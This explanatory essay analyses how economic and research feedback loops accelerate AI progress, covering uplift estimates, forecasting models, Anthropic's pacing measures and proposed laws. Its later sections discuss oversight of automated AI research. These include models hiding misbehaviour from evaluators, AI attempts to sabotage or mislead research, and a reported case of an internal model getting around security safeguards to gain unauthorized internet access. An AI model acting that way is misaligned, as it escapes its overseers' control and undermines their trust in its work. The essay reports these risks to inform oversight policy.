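Nobody has published that measurement, so Cunningham and colleagues use a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. If uplift rose from none (a factor of 1) to fourfold over those 16 points, each point multiplied it by about 1.09, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

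The fourfold figure comes from staff using Mythos Preview, a different model. If Mythos Preview were 14 or 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, the gain per point would be 10% or 8%, still well under 15%. The choice of uplift figure affects this result more than the point gap does.

| Source of the figure | Uplift | Gain per index point over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest measure of value | 1.4-fold | 2.1% |
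| METR's survey, highest measure of value | 2-fold | 4.4% |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code | 2.8-fold | 6.7% |
| Anthropic's poll | 4-fold | 9.1% |
| Anthropic's code count, taken at face value | 8-fold | 13.9% |

None of these reaches 15%. Even if an engineer who merged eight times as much code also did eight times as much research, the loop would still be slightly too weak.

That result depends on the threefold rate of algorithmic progress. Using Ho's tenfold rate instead, with research effort still tripling, lowers the threshold to about 7%. A fourfold uplift then meets the threshold, but a twofold uplift does not. Kwa's 2.8-fold uplift narrowly misses it, because the threshold is 7.3% before rounding. On these assumptions, whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration depends on whether Anthropic's staff or METR's respondents are right.

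The index gives reason to doubt the tenfold rate. If methods improved tenfold a year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, the best scores should have risen by about 25 points a year. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, they rose by about 17 points a year, which fits a threefold rate almost exactly. A tenfold rate would fit only if training compute had grown by about a third each year. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less training compute than outsiders had assumed makes slower compute growth more plausible, but a third a year is far below the usual estimates.

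OpenAI's coding agents are a research input, so they could also change the answer. If they account for 5% of research spending and grow 100-fold a year while all other inputs triple, total research effort grows about 3.6-fold a year. At the tenfold rate of algorithmic progress, the threshold then rises from 7.3% to 8.5%, and a fourfold uplift barely passes. If the agents account for 10% of spending, the threshold rises to 9.7% and the same uplift fails. The result could therefore depend on the agents' share of research spending, which OpenAI has not published.

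An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points produced an uplift of only 1.2, the next eight must have multiplied it by 3.3 to reach fourfold, which is about 16% per point and above the original 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them call the calibration in a METR note "very loose" and a first draft, and say the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link.

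### Why uplift overstates the gain in research effort

All the figures in the table of uplifts overstate the strength of the loop, because they describe how much more people produce. The condition depends on the gain in total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments, and an engineer who prepares experiments four times as fast does not get four times as many chips to run them on.

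Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one-third in research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort by only 59%, or 2.9% per index point. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, total effort rises 2.1-fold, or 4.9% per point. Both rates are below the 7% threshold that a fourfold uplift seemed to pass before this correction. Labour would need a weight of about 0.85 for the uplift to pass.

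The correction could go too far, because it assumes that AI makes people more productive but doesn't make experiments more productive. An AI system that spotted a failing training run early, or chose a better experiment, would get more knowledge from the same chips. OpenAI's agents already do much more monitoring of training runs than they did in January. But OpenAI's count of experiments doesn't reveal whether researchers now learn more from each one. Its researchers also hand over planning the least, though better choices there would save the most compute.

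## What expert panels and simulations forecast from each loop

A forecaster who thinks the economic loop drives AI progress can extend the trends in revenue and compute, then estimate when money, chips or power will run short. If the research loop is strong, those trends will underestimate progress, because most of the data comes from years when AI did little of the research. 80,000 Hours divides forecasters into two camps. One emphasises the research loop and expects steady progress, then an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The other emphasises chips and robots and expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

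### Extending the trend in revenue

The crudest forecast from the economic loop extrapolates AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes this calculation. Revenue at leading AI companies was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

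OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August 2026. It would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031 if it grew 4.1-fold a year, or in mid-2036 if it doubled each year. Growth will probably slow well before either date, because even if AI capital spending only doubled each year, it would reach 10% of US GDP in less than two years.

Revenue growth can also speed up without any feedback. Todd points out that the leading companies' combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 90 and triples every year, while another's starts at 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

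### Why a strong research loop outruns past trends

Forecasts of capability often start from METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolates from OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month's work. With one doubling every 218 days, a model would reach a one-month time horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow this trend and automated AI research to speed it up, so the forecast depends on both loops, although the calculation includes neither.

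Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the research loop is already making such trends obsolete. Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so methods must have been improving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery on the same chips takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

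Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help from AI to keep up the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold uplift that staff informally report. The agreement only weakly supports the guess, because people tend to overestimate their own uplift and METR's estimate of the speedup is very uncertain. If AI had sped up overall progress only 1.3-fold, and methods accounted for 60% of earlier progress, the same reasoning would give an uplift of about 2.3-fold before allowing for harder discoveries.

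How much progress the next three years bring depends on whether the acceleration continues. At the old pace, they would bring three years' worth. If the doubled pace holds, they would bring six. If the pace also doubles again at the start of the second and third years, they would bring 14. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Past trends can't rule out repeated doubling, but one measured doubling is too little evidence to expect it with confidence.

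### Davidson's framework and Epoch AI's GATE

Simulations let forecasters combine the two loops. An early example, Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023), starts with an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. The estimate is based on comparisons with the human brain.

The framework then divides research on AI software and chips into many tasks. Forecasters choose how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20% of those tasks from AI that can do all of them. As AI crosses this gap, it does more of the research, and the resulting improvements in software and chips raise effective compute further.

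The table shows how long it would take to cross a 10,000-fold gap if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year or not at all, and if methods improve at either of two rates.

| | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 9-fold a year, twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Training compute stays the same | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |

Faster research saves one year if compute keeps growing and more than four years if it doesn't, so a research loop that can run on a fixed stock of chips matters most when the economic loop stalls. But the bottom row is optimistic because it assumes researchers find methods just as quickly without more compute for experiments.

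The forecast date depends more on growth rates than on the total compute requirement, even though that requirement is extremely uncertain. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the top left cell, a thousandfold higher requirement delays the result by less than three years. With Davidson's original settings, the framework put AGI in 2040. Compute and methods then improved faster than expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

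Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) uses the same approach to research and also simulates the wider economy. In the model, AI that automates work raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more compute. With the median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. 80,000 Hours uses GATE as its example of a slower takeoff, in which most of the acceleration comes from chips and robots. Neither model's developers claim that it describes the period after full automation well, so both are more useful for studying how AI might reach full automation than what would follow.

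### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project bases its model on benchmarks instead of the human brain. It extends the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI could do all of a company's coding. Automated coding lets the company run experiments faster, but progress then depends increasingly on "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Once AI also matches the best human researchers in research taste, it can do all the research.

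The next stage depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the median settings it doesn't, and if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, which would allow self-sustaining acceleration. Growing compute can extend progress when better taste alone can't, and in some simulations the acceleration fades without more compute.

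The model takes the growth of compute from a separate forecast. It doesn't simulate automated chip research, chip production or the rest of the economy, so better AI can't strengthen the economic loop in the model. The model's estimate was a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, used his judgement to raise this to 60%, partly because the model omits automation of hardware and the economy, which could make a substantial difference in that time.

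The forecast also depends on the shape of the time-horizon trend. The project prefers a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last, even without automated research, because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, found that switching to a steady exponential, with his other settings unchanged, pushed his forecast for automated coding back five years, to 2034.

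Changing a model's assumptions about the research loop can also move the forecast date by years. The project's earlier model, published with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, put superhuman coding in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. About two of the five years between those dates came from assuming that AI would have a smaller effect on research before coding was fully automated. The earlier model had wrongly assumed that if AI doubled the output of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, however hard new discoveries became.

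METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, to test whether the extra detail is necessary. The model's median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. This forecast assumes that compute and algorithmic efficiency keep growing at current rates, so it depends on companies being able to keep paying for more chips.

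### How the forecast changed in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the report that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

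All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The table shows how the date varies with the method.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
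| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The methods mostly draw on information about a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasts would be. The February date is the least convincing because it comes from a model that gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened. The model itself may be wrong, and keeping only the simulations that matched what happened doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible explanations for the miss but reached no strong conclusion.

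The straight-line forecast is harder to dismiss because it assumes no further acceleration. AI could therefore take over AI research in 2027 even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration. But the forecast extrapolates from a short burst of progress, so its reliability depends on how accurately that burst was measured.

### What happens if compute growth slows

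Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI capabilities. In their model, better methods come only from compute used for experiments.

Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold a year, so effective compute grows 16-fold. If compute growth slows to a doubling each year, efficiency growth in the model eventually slows to a doubling too, and effective compute grows only fourfold a year. If researchers could keep improving methods at the old pace, effective compute would still grow eightfold a year.

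Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. They forecast that this slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they need comes after it starts. If the pace of progress halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2031 arrives three years late.

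Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation, although gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models.

This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the most important assumption for the research loop, that extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and colleagues show that adding human researchers leaves the result unchanged if their number grows at the same rate as compute. The number of human researchers could plausibly grow at that rate, since the same investors pay for both, but AI researchers could become more productive without new chips. The long delays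 are therefore best read as a forecast for a world where the research loop can't run without the economic loop.

### Why a six-week training delay might cost only days

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

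The delay is so short because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and using existing models. As a rough illustration, suppose the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one. Getting it 42 days late sets research back by 6% of 42 days, or about 2.5 days.

The delayed training run can also use anything researchers discover in the meantime. If methods improve threefold a year, six weeks of research makes the run about 13% more efficient. The company can also keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning, so progress doesn't depend on pretraining alone.

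A delay that applies to every new AI system has a much larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to study a rule that makes a company wait before using each new system for research. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The rule lengthens every cycle of the research loop, and each late system delays the ones after it.

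Reducing research compute has an even larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This limit would directly slow the search for better methods, unlike a late training run.

The 2-to-3-day figure also leaves out the economic loop, because the AI Futures Project's model doesn't simulate revenue. Anthropic could lose customers if it released a model late, and lower revenue could mean fewer chips a year or two later. If those customers went to competitors, however, the delay would hurt Anthropic's economic loop much more than the industry's.

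### What experts and insiders expect

Forecasters have answered different questions, so it is easy to compare their answers unfairly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) estimated the probability that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

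A threefold acceleration means three years of growth in one year. If effective compute normally grows 13.5-fold a year, it would have to grow about 2,500-fold in that year. To avoid relying on pretraining loss, the study defined progress by how a hypothetical expert panel would judge the economic value of different models, using benchmarks and other evidence.

METR later found that progress at Anthropic had doubled, which suggests that the 2025 probabilities were too low. The finding doesn't settle the question, because progress had doubled rather than tripled, and METR measured only one company's progress on well-specified tasks. Specialists were also surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

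In May 2026, Axios reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark described a system that a person could tell to "Make a better version of yourself" and that would do so without help. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, because the successor might be only slightly better or take a long time to train. Clark knows more about Anthropic's research than most forecasters do, but also has a stake in how the public sees the company.

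Questions about broader milestones have produced much later dates. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people in every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for a milestone's probability by a given year or the year a milestone would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most experts have thought little about such forecasts.

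Even the earlier date, 2047, is much later than the forecast of Lifland and colleagues, who give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts could differ partly because the academics answered about three years before METR's report. The 2047 milestone also requires AI to do "every" task, so its date depends on whichever task proves hardest for AI. Rapid progress in AI research would bring that date much closer only if the resulting systems also became good at work whose results are hard to check.

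### Capability is only one limit on the effects

A more capable model brings in no extra revenue until customers use it. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment, even if AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration. 80,000 Hours also considers a future in which AI becomes extremely good at mathematics and coding, but the economy carries on as before because there are so many other things AI still can't do.

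Either limit could slow the economic loop more than the research loop. The economic loop's revenue depends on many customers changing how they work, while the research loop depends on a handful of AI companies whose staff already use the latest models. Those companies have organisational limits too (human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic), but they can reorganise much faster than a whole economy can. Research could therefore accelerate for some time with modest effects elsewhere. But Anthropic's 13-fold revenue growth in a year shows that some customers can change quickly when a product is useful enough.

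### Observations that would tell the loops apart

Fast progress by itself fits either loop. These observations would help show which one is driving it.

| Observation | If the research loop dominates | If the economic loop dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows | Models keep improving at a similar pace | Progress slows too |
| Timing of faster progress | Soon after researchers get a better model | After new data centers open |
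| Abilities that improve fastest | Coding and AI research | A wide range of work that customers pay for |
| Companies that pull ahead | Those with the best internal models | Those with the most revenue and chips |
| Research productivity gained per index point | Keeps rising | Stays about the same |

The first test is the clearest, but it can't be run until compute growth slows. Results from the others are harder to attribute to one loop. For example, companies with the best models also tend to have growing revenue, and coding is both part of AI research and one of the main things customers buy.

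Changes in training can also produce gains that look like the effect of a stronger research loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual coding problems that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. An acceleration limited to the kinds of tasks companies train for is weaker evidence that the loop has strengthened.

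Kokotajlo suggests a way to check this explanation. Companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little compute, but not once it made up most of a training run. If it grew tenfold a year from 1% of training compute, it would reach 10% of the original budget after one year and the entire original budget after two. A speedup from this source should then fade, while one from the research loop could continue.

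Public models are a poor basis for any of these tests. According to Mowshowitz, a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate of progress, could explain the data from those models. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Revenue is easier to observe. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates for AGI, and growth of twofold or less to later ones. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate had risen 3.5-fold. That is good evidence that the economic loop still has funding, but it doesn't measure how much of the next model's improvement will come from AI's own research. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would address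 that question much more directly.

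## How the loops differ in risk and in how they can be watched and slowed

A company needs the agreement of many outsiders to speed up the economic loop. Chip suppliers, landlords and lenders had to agree to Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments, and the company's stock-market filing made the total public. A company can speed up the research loop just by giving its own staff a better model, running on chips it already has, before anyone outside knows the model exists.

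| | Economic loop | Research loop |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Often years, because someone has to finance and build data centers | Possibly none, because staff can use a model as soon as it exists |
| Public traces | Company accounts, loans, building permits, chip sales | Few, unless the company publishes its records or lets outsiders in |
| Who can slow it | Customers, lenders, chip makers, power companies, local authorities | The company's managers, or a government with power over its internal work |
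| Who gains most | AI companies, their suppliers, and countries with factories and energy | Whoever has the most chips and the best methods |

METR's study of Anthropic shows that a warning about the research loop can come late. Anthropic's scores began rising faster around October 2025, but METR published its estimate about a year later, and could do so only because Anthropic had given METR's staff access to the company.

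When a company delays releasing its models, faster research increases the amount of progress the public hasn't seen yet. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it. If research becomes five times as fast, the public will be behind by what used to be 15 months of progress, rather than three.

### Who gains power

Forethought expects the balance of power to depend on how much of the supply chain AI has taken over when progress accelerates.

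| Work that AI has taken over | Who controls the acceleration | Countries most likely to be involved |
|---|---|---|
| AI software research | Owners of existing AI chips and the best methods | United States |
| Software and chip research | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip industry | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands |
| Software research, chip research and chip production | The same owners, the chip industry, and much of mining, construction and energy | United States and its allies, China, the Gulf states, many others |

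Power is most concentrated in the first row, where a single company could pull far ahead of everyone else. The last row spreads power most widely, but Forethought thinks it may favour authoritarian countries, which can often expand their industry faster.

A small lead can become a large one even if progress speeds up equally at every company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, the leader has 1.9 times as much as its rival. If both companies progress five times as fast, the same three months give the leader 26 times as much. The gap would be smaller if the rival could copy the leader's methods, which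 is harder when the leader has not released the models built with them.

Power could also become more concentrated inside the leading company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that a company with far fewer researchers might leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change could briefly give political elites outside the company extra power, which they could use to capture institutions.

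The economic loop concentrates power too, because the companies with the most revenue can buy the most chips. But they earn that revenue by selling access to their models, so their customers also get some of the new capabilities.

### Why a research-led acceleration could be more dangerous

Sudden gains in capability leave less time to prepare safeguards. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to develop and test, and a new generation of models arrives every six months. The safeguard is then ready for the next generation. If the interval shrinks to six weeks, four generations arrive before the safeguard is ready.

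AI could also speed up safety research, but perhaps by less than it speeds up capability research. Chan and colleagues argue that safety is harder to measure than capability, because a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can look like one that has stopped misbehaving. Researchers can make quick progress on tasks that have a reliable score, which safety research often lacks.

Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI agents produce more code and experiments to check, while a company employs fewer people who know its systems well enough to check them. Human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026.

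Automation can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs of their work and companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Whether it does depends partly on whether companies use the time that AI saves researchers for oversight or for making models more capable.

An AI system that writes training code, produces training data and tests the next model could pass its own faults on to that model. In the economic loop, each generation reaches customers, who find many of the faults that tests missed. In the research loop, a company could train several generations before anyone outside the company used one, and each might help check the next. It is hard to judge how serious this risk is because there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

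Some dangers don't depend on a model being released. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access.

### Reasons to worry about the economic loop as well

If better methods need more experiments, the research loop will run short of compute and slow to a pace that outsiders can anticipate. Tracking the chip supply would then give warning of the loop's progress, and limiting the supply would help control it, so the two loops would differ much less.

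The acceleration may also stay narrow, with AI improving quickly only at tasks whose results are easy to check. This would be more reassuring about jobs than about security, because a computer can check whether an attack on software works. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while remaining mediocre at most office work.

The order in which capabilities arrive could matter more than the overall pace. Faster research might even make the world safer if defences arrived before the threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that predicts attacks with biological or chemical weapons. If predicting attacks is easier to automate than developing the weapons, speeding up AI research would help at every level of danger.

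The economic loop has its own harms. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that worsens the risks of AI. Debt and long contracts add to this pressure, because a company with commitments as large as Anthropic's has a strong reason to release a model on schedule.

The economic loop also disrupts more people's lives, since it grows by selling AI that does their work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such a change does more harm the faster it happens, as some economists believe was the case when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing workers. People who could retrain over ten years may not be able to do so in two.

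The research loop is harder to notice and stop, but the economic loop supplies much of the money and motive for running it. A company under financial pressure may hand more of its research to AI than it would otherwise think wise, so policies that address only one loop could miss much of the danger.

### What Anthropic's three measures do

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced three measures that each weaken a different link in the loops.

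| Measure | Link it weakens | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, to January | Compute to better models | Experiments and work on existing models |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Better models to revenue | Use of those models inside Anthropic |
| Wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Better models to better research | Safety research, and capabilities research with older models |

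The training delay is useful even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, as the AI Futures Project estimates. Anthropic wants the time mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A thief who copied the weights would get the result of the training run without paying for it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

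The release pause addresses misuse by outsiders. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. But a release pause on its own could make the research loop harder to watch. The best models would stay inside the company, and chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead. The pause slows the research loop only if it eventually reduces the money available for compute.

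The 14-day wait is the only measure aimed directly at the research loop. Lifland estimates the effect a waiting period would have if companies kept to it throughout the acceleration.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

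These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Amodei proposes the longer period for legislation and describes Anthropic's 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day period could grow over time.

Critics consider a two-week wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days. The actual delay may be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

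A waiting period also requires a definition of what counts as a new model. Companies improve existing models continually with reinforcement learning, and a series of small updates might never trigger the wait. Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day rule generously assume that it applies to every incremental improvement.

Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic gave up by taking these measures. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Evaluators with employee-level access could settle this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and wants the law to require them at every frontier company.

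Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have expected safer products to sell better, or concluded that the measures would cost very little.

Some critics doubt that companies will slow down at all. One of them, Giansiracusa, says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, "Zero chance there will be a slowdown." OpenAI and Anthropic have since both delayed training runs, but delays of a few weeks at two companies fall far short of an industry-wide slowdown.

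The deeper disagreement is about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei's approach could work without China's agreement if a year of extra caution would be enough, but almost certainly not if it would take five years.

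### Laws and proposals for each link

Chip export controls limit the compute available for both loops in the countries they target. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three chip bills: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei argues that slowing China makes it safer for American companies to slow down too. But export controls do not slow a company that already has its chips, and they give researchers without enough chips a reason to look for more efficient methods.

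Data-center permits affect domestic compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $85 billion would buy about 2.2 gigawatts, slightly more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. But refusing a permit today mainly reduces the compute available years from now. Residents' usual objections also have little to do with the research a data center would support.

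Disclosure laws make the loops easier to see without directly slowing either. California's law is unusual in covering the research loop before a model's release. Chan and colleagues explain that it requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These rules cover plans and incidents, so a company could comply with them without revealing that its research was accelerating.

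Revenue is also an awkward trigger for rules about the research loop, since a company could do dangerous research before it earned much. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes covering companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^25 calculations to train today will take about a ninth as many in two years, so increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold.

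A ban on recursive self-improvement would target the research loop itself. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar has called such a ban a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be narrower than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September and which has not become law.

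It is hard to decide what to ban. A ban on all AI help with AI research would cover using models to write code that filters training data, which AI companies have done for years. A ban on only fully autonomous research would permit a laboratory where AI did almost everything and a person approved each step. Amodei's waiting period avoids the question of autonomy by limiting how soon a company can use a new model, whether people or AI direct the research.

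In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposes a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Its effect would depend on what counts as control, since a researcher who has to approve 500 AI-written changes a day is formally in charge but cannot read them all carefully.

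Lifland prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety. Amodei's rule allows progress when safety keeps up, but someone has to judge whether it has, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes about that. A compute limit is easier to define, although inspectors would still have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research and customer service.

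### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how much companies have automated AI research and how well people oversee it. The table describes six that come from a company's ordinary records.

| Indicator | What a rise could mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute used by internal AI agents | AI does more of the research | More efficient models could do more work with less compute |
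| Compute as a share of research spending | AI is replacing staff | A large training run has the same effect |
| Share of staff time spent directing and checking AI | People have moved from research to supervision | Time spent says little about how well they check |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | People control fewer decisions | Written rules may differ from practice |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by type of review | Oversight is falling behind | Companies may define defects differently |
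| Attempts by AI to sabotage or mislead research | The research needs more oversight | AI may hide some attempts |

Several indicators together are more informative than any one of them. Suppose compute rises from 60% to 80% of a company's research spending. If the extra compute went to one large training run, AI may be doing no more of the research than before. If it went to internal agents while staff spent more time checking the agents' work, automation probably explains the rise.

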